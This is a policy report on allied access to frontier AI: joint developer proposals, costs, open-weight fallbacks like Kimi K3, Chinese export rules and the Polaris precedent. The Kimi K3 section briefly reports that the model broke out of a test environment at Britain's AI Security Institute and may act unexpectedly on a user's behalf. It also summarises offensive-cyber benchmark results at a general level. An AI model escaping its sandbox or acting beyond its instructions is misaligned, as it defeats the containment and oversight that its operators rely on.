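Belfield proposes using access to chips to bring companies into the partnership. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps exclusively, to the partnership for a fixed period. No law would forbid a company from training a frontier model alone, but it could not get the latest chips in time. It could instead train smaller models, adapt the partnership's models, or join the partnership.

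The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Belfield does not name a legal owner for the weights, but he describes two ways to share the model. In one, the partnership keeps the weights and members use the model through hosted access. In the other, the partnership sends the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, and these licensees can adapt the model and offer it to local users under monitoring. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations.

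An ally would be much safer with a licensed copy, because Washington could not switch it off remotely unless the hardware allowed it. Elsewhere in the same paper, Belfield discusses chips that stop working properly unless someone keeps renewing a digital certificate. If the licensed copies ran on such chips and Washington controlled the certificates, it could stop the copies by letting the certificates expire.

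Allies would have little formal power. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority, and by votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three because they could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. Instead, the US government would decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

Belfield also sees a serious drawback in the fourth phase, which would take the West "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". This would concentrate power, slow decisions and leave fewer companies trying different approaches. He argues that rising costs are concentrating the industry anyway, and that a project involving several governments would be harder to misuse than a purely corporate or national one. He wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

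The June 2026 suspension makes this drawback look worse for allies. When Anthropic's two newest models went offline, a European company could still buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. If one partnership had trained all the leading models, a single order could have cut off access to all of them.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint AI developer without the United States. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to compete alone. They do not list the founding members, but the group would probably centre on Europe, since most of the computing projects they mention are there.

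These countries would start with far less computing power than the United States. The blueprint, published in November 2025, puts the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. These figures come from the incomplete Epoch AI data discussed earlier, but the gap is too large for the missing data to change the conclusion.

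Abecassis and colleagues hoped to close part of the gap with five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. That date now looks unrealistic. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories only on 30 July 2026. It offered up to €10 billion of public money; the earlier ambition was €20 billion.

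They also hope to do more with fewer chips by pursuing new methods, and to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the large companies. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes anyone who came from such a country, so a French scientist who has spent 20 years in California counts as a potential recruit.

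The blueprint leaves the founding members to decide who owns the weights and who may run them. They could license the model to members, run it centrally, publish it, or combine these options. The blueprint also sets no voting rule. It calls for managers who can act quickly under the oversight of member states, and it suggests that each member's rights could depend on what it contributes. It also argues that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than one state to withhold a model from everyone else.

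They project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion and $3 billion in 2025. A leading developer may need several such runs and clusters. They think that members could produce frontier models "in the next few years", but warn that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

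In *The Moonshot*, published days after the June suspension, Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that a full alternative to American AI would cost about $500 billion over four years. He thinks the project makes sense only if the best models become decisive for a country's security and economy and the United States cannot be trusted to supply them. Elsewhere, he urges allies to negotiate for access and buy American AI.

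He names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts that they would risk their security ties with Washington. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access on slightly worse terms and without full voting rights.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
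| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents for programming | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his numbers for chips and data centres could be "off by a lot" but that he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

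The member states would own the developer, and therefore its model weights, but it would work like a private company led by about seven well-paid founders. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to explain the government's limits to the company and the company's needs to ministers. Leicht does not set out a voting rule or a veto for individual members. The first users would be member governments and companies with high security needs. Governments might then have to push other businesses to choose the project's models over American ones.

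Leicht thinks the company would have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after its first clusters started. If all went well, it could release a frontier model within about two years of its launch. He does not expect any of this to happen, because it would mean asking cautious finance ministries for $500 billion for a speculative technology.

| | Sofi | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
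|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights | The ally whose data trained the model | Not specified; the partnership holds them | Founding members decide | A company owned by the member states |
| Who may run the model | The ally, within American export rules | Members, by hosted access or through licensed local organisations | Founding members decide | Member governments first, then businesses |
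| Votes and vetoes | None; separate agreements | Washington decides after consulting allies | No voting rule | Full members vote; no stated veto |
| Cost | No estimate | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | $20.6 billion for one leading cluster in 2028 | About $500 billion over four years |
| Time | No estimate | One to two years per stage, after a pilot | "The next few years" | About two years to a frontier model |

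### The estimates and current spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, much of it in infrastructure for AI. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year:

125 ÷ 700 ≈ 18%

The comparison makes the project look weaker than it would be, because the five companies also need computers to serve billions of customers. Leicht's developer would have few customers at first and could use most of its chips for research.

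The cost projections in the Oxford blueprint look too low. The blueprint projected that the leading cluster would cost $10.8 billion to build in 2027, but Leicht reports that Anthropic was already paying $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent xAI's Colossus cluster in 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because rent includes electricity and the owner's profit. The blueprint also cautions that its method has significant limitations.

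The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues' $20.6 billion is for a single cluster, while Leicht's $500 billion includes staff, experiments, failed attempts and the AI agents that do much of a developer's programming. A finance ministry deciding whether to join would need the broader figure.

### Speed and secrecy

International projects are often slow, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how soon a data centre gets electricity affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht's project would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which is 50 to 60 times as much power. If the loss grew in proportion, a year's delay would cost $25–30 billion.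 A public project with few customers would lose less revenue, but it would still fall a year further behind its rivals.

Leicht replies that Germany built gas terminals within ten months during the energy crisis of 2022. He would also keep civil servants out of the company's daily work. But his timetable depends on American programming agents until the project has its own, and it could lose access to them before then. Anthropic has already limited the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

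Spreading the computers among member countries would please their governments but could slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed. Abecassis and colleagues would therefore concentrate the work in a few core facilities, so not every member would have one.

More members also means more people who could leak the weights. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. He ranks an allied project below a purely national one for security, but points out that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies and argues that state protection would still be better than what companies provide. In 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research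 organisation RAND, and defending against determined states requires the top two.

Leicht's plan depends on other developers' secrets leaking. He wants to hire researchers from American companies partly for the techniques they would bring, and calls this a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage. He expects the opportunity to shrink as those companies divide their work into closed teams.

### Free riding and defection

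A government could let others pay for a joint developer and buy the finished model later. Abecassis and colleagues would discourage this by tying licences to contributions. That would not work if the founders published the weights, because countries that had paid nothing could then run the same model.

A member could also join and then leave for a better offer. Leicht expects Washington to tempt individual countries with data centres or exemptions from export controls. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and computers at the start, with no way to take them back if they leave early. Members who stayed would own shares in a company that might become valuable.

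Leicht calls raising the money "technically simple and politically difficult". The European Union would also face legal difficulties. Brookings points out that all member states must agree to changes in the EU's long-term budget, that new sources of revenue need national ratification, and that repayment of the EU's pandemic borrowing begins in 2028. Opponents would probably also challenge common borrowing for AI in court.

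guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes a cheaper test of whether the coalition would hold. Allies would first pool their strengths in chip machinery, memory, energy and data to bargain for access to American models. If that worked, they would save $500 billion. If it failed because Washington picked off members one at a time, they would have learned this before building anything. If the coalition held but access remained insecure, they could use it to start Leicht's project.

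### Washington's reasons to share or obstruct

The United States already has the leading developers, so it needs a reason to include allies. Sofi argues that the United States loses when allies duplicate research on worse computers, and that China has no comparable network of allied scientists. Belfield adds that allies could share the cost and contribute chipmaking, talent and electricity. He says they could threaten to build a rival together if the United States refused, but doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would give up American military protection to do it.

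The argument about cost has weakened since Belfield wrote in 2024. He thought the largest companies might be able to afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but only by staking their future on it, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state effort. Five American companies were together on course to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, without funding from allied governments. The argument about chips still holds, because the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

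The danger for a project without the United States is that Washington could obstruct it by withholding chips. The projects proposed by Leicht and by Abecassis and colleagues would both rely on American chips. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for a large new customer and that American officials would not take the project seriously at first. If officials blocked the chips anyway, Leicht's plan is for members to hold back the machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. Brookings rejects such threats because they would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. It recommends a smaller effort in robotics and critical infrastructure, using foreign models where allies can adapt them safely.

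Pax Silica could become another obstacle. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the countries that had signed Washington's AI Opportunity Statement in June. The draft said that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but American officials could apply the same wording to an allied AI developer. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

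### The laboratory announced in Paris

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg took the first concrete step towards a joint frontier AI developer on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris with the European Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative's research laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

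Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit company that a consortium of the participating states will own. The consortium will pool public computing time, and the laboratory will hire researchers and choose projects. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering support instead of cash. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD, so the laboratory will have an American supplier from the start.

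The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals the full-time use of:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 processors

Leicht's project would need about 3 million. If the processors were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a full year's allocation would be enough for one training run of about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, with no time left for experiments. A run of that size is just above the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights in January 2025.

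The laboratory may not try to match the leading American models. Its planned subjects include simulation, tools for scientific research, and models that predict how physical scenes change. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint effort would attract talent and build skills even if it never reached the frontier. Leicht thinks a smaller project would not solve the problem of a cut-off, because countries would still lack the best models when they needed them most.

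European companies announced larger sums at the same meeting. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity for advanced models, and that 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. These are commercial ventures, and the article doesn't mention any right for governments to use the results.

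The laboratory's founders want to practise open science and create companies from its research. They have not yet decided how to license its models or whether to publish the weights.

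## Open-weight models as a fallback, and the test of Kimi K3

The European laboratory announced in Paris will not start work until 2027. An ally that lost its American models before then would have to rely on open-weight models, and most of the strongest are Chinese. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched one called Kimi K3. A week later, AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published an assessment of it. The assessment is the clearest public evidence of what an ally could still do after a cut-off, at least in cybersecurity.

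Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Soon after launch it ranked third in the world for general ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text answers, at a 40% lower price. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 during the June suspension. An ally running Kimi K3 on its own computers would therefore have had a model about as good for ordinary office work.

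### The two tests

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of a model's skill at attacking computers.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models get credit for partial progress. The first steps are to reach the flawed code and crash the program. Harder steps are to read and change the browser's memory, and then to control what the program does next. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

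Kimi K3 scored 32%. The previous best open-weight model at such work, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average:

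(10 × 17 − 32) ÷ 9 ≈ 15.3

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32, on average | 28.5 of 32, on average |
| Complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The result on code execution is firmer than the one on complete attacks. Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts at code execution, which would be very unlikely if it could fully exploit even 10% of such flaws. Its one success in ten attempts at a complete attack is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

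UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, while they rated the other models on a wider range of tasks. The simulated network was also easier to break into than a real company's monitored network would be, because it had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in for the attacker.

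### What a defender would lose

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on, and the models refuse much of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A Belgian security team without a place on an American access list might therefore get more help with authorised trial attacks from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, though criminals can download the same weights.

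Both tests also measured the ability to attack, but an ally needs a fallback mainly for defence. Neither test covers repairing a flaw or detecting an intruder. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, whereas members of Project Glasswing used Mythos to find unknown ones. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such a fallback would provide a minimum capability without matching frontier models, but that much defensive work does not need a frontier model, including sorting through logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. An ally that switched to Kimi K3 could probably continue most of this work. It would lose much more in the search for deep flaws in browsers and operating systems, where the best American models were furthest ahead.

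### How far open-weight models lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, measured how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones. Testers gave GLM-5.2 and older closed models the same 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

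AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since brought some of the largest jumps it had observed. Later results support the warning. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity but still 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. That puts it roughly level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

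The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own tests of Kimi K3. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's set of long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some of them, a few months after the first closed models did. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of security than with reliability over a long operation, including the ability to recover from setbacks.

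Measures of general ability are less consistent. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on one benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a different index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, and suggested that the lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. The company behind that index had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models, which may explain part of the difference.

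These lags are measured between new models, but a copy of Kimi K3 on a ministry's server stays as it was in July while attackers move on to newer models. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the general ranking. An ally that relies on stored weights therefore has to keep replacing them, which is possible only if someone keeps publishing better ones.

### Chips and staff

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so a few ordinary disks can store them. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of such memory:

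1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

At least 18 H100s are therefore needed just to hold the model. It also needs memory for each user's documents and enough chips to answer at a reasonable speed, and Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips cost between $1.9 million and $3.2 million:

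64 × $30,000 = $1,920,000
64 × $50,000 = $3,200,000

A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and the estimate leaves out staff. Still, a large bank could afford one installation. A government would need many more to serve its ministries, hospitals and power companies at the same time. At these prices, $100 million spent entirely on hardware would buy 31 to 52 installations.

Hosted open-weight models can look cheaper than this, but a developer can withdraw hosted access. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. Those prices don't apply to an ally that runs a model itself, which pays for its chips even when nobody is using them, and a fallback may stand idle for most of the year.

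The people who run the model must also know how to control it. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the model broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. A hospital that connected the model to its systems would need staff to limit what the model can reach, revoke its permissions and notice when it misbehaves.

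Many users avoid this work by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company. The Little Tech Association, an American group representing technology start-ups, pointed out in a July letter that most people will use models of this size through such companies even when the weights are public. If a Danish ministry rents Kimi K3 from an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to stop, just as it could with Claude. The ministry has an independent fallback only if it keeps its own copy of the weights and has access to chips outside American control.

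### Woodward and Rogoyski's portfolio

Woodward and Rogoyski think countries without a frontier developer should give up on training frontier models and spend much smaller sums on the parts of AI they can control. They stress that their cost figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What a country buys | Indicative cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
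| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the market |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the models |

They also advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a further backup. Organisations should store the weights locally and own or reserve enough computing power to run them, because a foreign download site can close as easily as a hosted service. They should also regularly practise switching their most important systems from the hosted model to the local one.

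A Portuguese power company that used Claude to review changes to its grid-control software could run the same reviews on a local copy of Kimi K3 once a month and record which faults the local model missed. It would know before any cut-off which reviews its engineers would have to do by hand. Without these practice runs, it might discover during an emergency that its software did not work with Kimi K3.

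The advice to use suppliers in different countries is awkward for an American ally, because the second supplier would be Chinese. A ministry that bought hosted access from Moonshot would be sending its documents to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. Running Chinese weights at home avoids this, but the model itself may still be unsafe. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may miss. An ally's budget for independent testing would have to cover these differences too.

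The United States gives its own agencies similar advice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski do not want any of this to displace ordinary security work, such as installing patches and changing default passwords. They think a pound spent on this work in critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

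### National projects and Britain's computers

Few countries have this kind of capacity without American involvement. About half of the national projects in the CNAS index have an American partner. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment.

Whether a project with an American partner could serve as a fallback depends on what the partner does. The data centre could keep running Kimi K3 after a cut-off if the partner only sold the chips, but the service could stop if the partner operates the data centre or supplies a hosted model. An ally would therefore need to check each partner's role rather than just count partnerships.

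Britain is one of the better-prepared allies. Its government has committed £2 billion to a plan, launched in January 2025, to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Within a year of the launch, capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second), mainly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A consortium of British firms is using the machine to build an open-weight national model. The government also plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030.

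Isambard-AI draws roughly 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. It is therefore far too small to train a rival to Claude, but it could run existing models on a useful scale. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a large cluster needs at most 1.8 kilowatts per chip, or about 115 kilowatts for 64 chips:

5,000 ÷ 115 ≈ 43

At that rate, the machine's power supply could support more than 40 installations of Kimi K3. Whether it could run that many would depend on its chips and on its current users giving up their computing time. A government that counts on a research computer in an emergency needs an agreement about who must stop work and how quickly.

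Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". This fits the events of 2026, when Britain had to lobby to regain early access to American models. But some technical exposure remains, because Britain could run only the open-weight models that others had chosen to publish.

### Beijing's draft licences

Chinese companies have published strong models freely so far, but their government may not let them continue. In July, a Business Standard column described reports that the Commerce Ministry had met major technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. On 16 October, the Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would require an export licence for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models.

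ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers any model that meets one of its criteria. One is training with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold the AI Diffusion Rule used for American weights. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Another is having at least two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 does. The last is ranking in the world's top ten on a public evaluation, possibly for a quality as narrow as training efficiency.

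China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so an ally that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, but the licensing rules would affect its successors. Hosted access to Chinese models would also remain free of the controls, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The controls would therefore restrict the more dependable fallback for an ally, since nobody can recall downloaded weights, but Beijing could later order companies to stop hosted services.

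Network defenders could lose more than other users. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would also require licences for some AI tools that find software flaws, and would ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical systems.

The effect of the rules depends largely on how the ministries issue the licences. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) notes that the Commerce Ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, which could let most publication continue as before. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. One part has applied since October, requiring companies to register before they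 sell the listed technologies abroad or license them to foreign users.

Chinese developers changed their releases without waiting for the final rules. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had launched the newest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights. Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. Both companies' recent models have also improved at defence, so the changes may suit a hospital that wants help protecting its network, though a team that stages trial attacks might prefer the older Kimi K3.

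### Washington and Chinese weights

Reports in July that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models met organised opposition. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association wrote on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking the government to base safeguards on a model's abilities and uses instead of on whether its weights were public. The association accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary country operates remotely, but wanted businesses that run published weights themselves to be left alone.

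Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the first version and were arguing the opposite to policymakers that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

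Pressure on Chinese developers grew in the autumn. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused them of "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on this. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

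Washington could therefore weaken the fallback without banning its use. If Chinese developers do rely on American models and chips, protecting those models and rationing those chips would also slow the supply of new open-weight models to allies. An ally could lose access to American models at the same time as its backup was falling behind.

A report from the House Homeland Security Committee has since called for rules on Chinese models and for work with allies on the issue, though it does not bind the government or any ally. The chairmen's foreword compares the models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it. If Washington took the same view of AI, it could ask allies to remove Chinese models from their critical systems, including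 the copies they kept for emergencies.

The committee also wants an American alternative, because it found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. Allies could keep the weights of such a model whatever Washington later decided, and would no longer have to choose between a Chinese model and a much weaker one.

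## Earlier cases of dependence on an ally's technology: Polaris, GPS and CoCom

Long before frontier AI existed, American allies depended on technology that Washington controlled. Britain has bought its nuclear missiles from the United States since 1963, and the European Union had no satellite navigation service of its own until 2016. From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies used a committee called CoCom to decide together which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. These arrangements lasted for decades, long enough to show how well the United States kept its promises and what an ally paid for an alternative.

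### The missile Britain lost

In 1960 the British government gave up Blue Streak, a missile on which it had spent about £60 million. It expected to buy Skybolt instead, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. TIME's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt* reported that the United States had promised Britain at least 100 Skybolts, and that Britain had built many of its defence plans around them. In return, President Eisenhower got a base for American missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland.

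Skybolt ran late and over budget. When President Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962, he had already decided not to buy it for American forces. According to the US State Department's *Skybolt* (1962), a record of their talks, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected only 20 to 30% of the missiles to work reliably. Britain had no alternative to Skybolt. The United States had two other systems, and Kennedy said he would have gone ahead with Skybolt if it had had none.

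Macmillan relied on what he called a gentlemen's understanding with Eisenhower, not on the terms of the purchase agreement. He had heard doubts about Skybolt over the years but had taken them for rumours from rival firms or services. He now blamed himself for not continuing with a British missile.

Leicht describes the allies' loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 as "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy. Similarly, Kennedy cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and performance, not to disarm Britain. But his officials had prepared alternatives for Britain, while allies were offered none in June 2026. On 10 December, before the Nassau meeting, McNamara told Kennedy that he would offer Britain three other ways to meet its needs, according to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962).

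Kennedy first proposed that the two countries split the remaining $200 million cost of developing Skybolt. For $100 million, Britain would have benefited from some $450 million of American work. Macmillan declined because he doubted that the missile would succeed, and he also refused Hound Dog, another missile for bombers. He wanted Polaris, which submarines fire from under water. Kennedy feared that this would upset other allies and suggested studying the idea over the winter, but he agreed two days later. The American record shows that he was anxious to answer charges of bad faith. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, had also warned him that a rift with Britain would damage NATO far more than a row with France.

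### What Britain controlled and what it had to ask for

Kennedy and Macmillan agreed in the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (Kennedy, 1962) that the United States would supply Polaris missiles to Britain "on a continuing basis". Britain would assign its Polaris force to NATO but could use it independently if the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two leaders also promised to work towards a multilateral NATO nuclear force. Britain kept its missiles even though the allies never created that force.

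The terms of supply are in the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963).

| Part of the force | Who provided it | What Britain would keep if American help stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Britain | The submarines |
| Warheads | Britain, with American technical help under a separate agreement | Finished warheads and its own designers |
| Missiles, guidance, launching and fire-control equipment | United States | Everything already delivered, until it needed American parts |
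| Spare parts, training and use of test ranges | United States | Its stocks, trained crews and technical documents |
| Decision to fire | Britain | The decision |

Britain had much less control over an earlier generation of American missiles on its soil. Under the terms the UK Government (1958) published, the United States provided the warheads and both governments had to agree to a launch.

The Polaris agreement protected Britain from receiving inferior missiles. American contractors had to build Britain's missiles from the same documents and to the same quality standards as the US Navy's, and the two countries had to share later improvements to the system. Britain paid the normal American price plus 5% towards development costs. It also needed American consent before giving any other country access to the missiles or information about them, much like the restriction on allied chip buyers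 in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The agreement's 16 articles include no procedure for either government to end it. In 1982 the two governments applied it to Britain's purchase of Trident II, the successor system (UK Government, *Exchange of Notes*, 1983). By then Britain had depended on American submarine missiles for two decades. Trident increased that dependence because Britain draws the missiles from a stock in the US state of Georgia that it shares with the US Navy.

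### How secure the promise was

In 1987 a British minister asked how easily the United States could abandon its obligations. *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987) contains the reply from an air commodore on the staff of Britain's most senior officer. He judged the Polaris terms to be as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, but either side could end the separate 1958 agreement on nuclear information with a year's notice. He could not guarantee that Washington would keep cooperating if it thought its interests were suffering or British capabilities were inadequate.

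This had partly happened before, when Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1960s and the United States withdrew its support from all but basic technical matters. The United States restored and extended the exchange after Britain resumed testing and showed that it could complete Chevaline, an improved warhead system for Polaris, on its own. The air commodore thought these successes had opened the way to the nuclear side of Trident. Technical skill probably helped Britain's AI Security Institute in much the same way in 2026.

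He found that Britain had almost no leverage. It had recently lent the United States some tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, but this was a tiny share of what the Americans needed. British technical advice had been helpful, but no single contribution could have been used to bargain. He did not discuss bases such as Holy Loch, which Macmillan clearly thought the United States valued.

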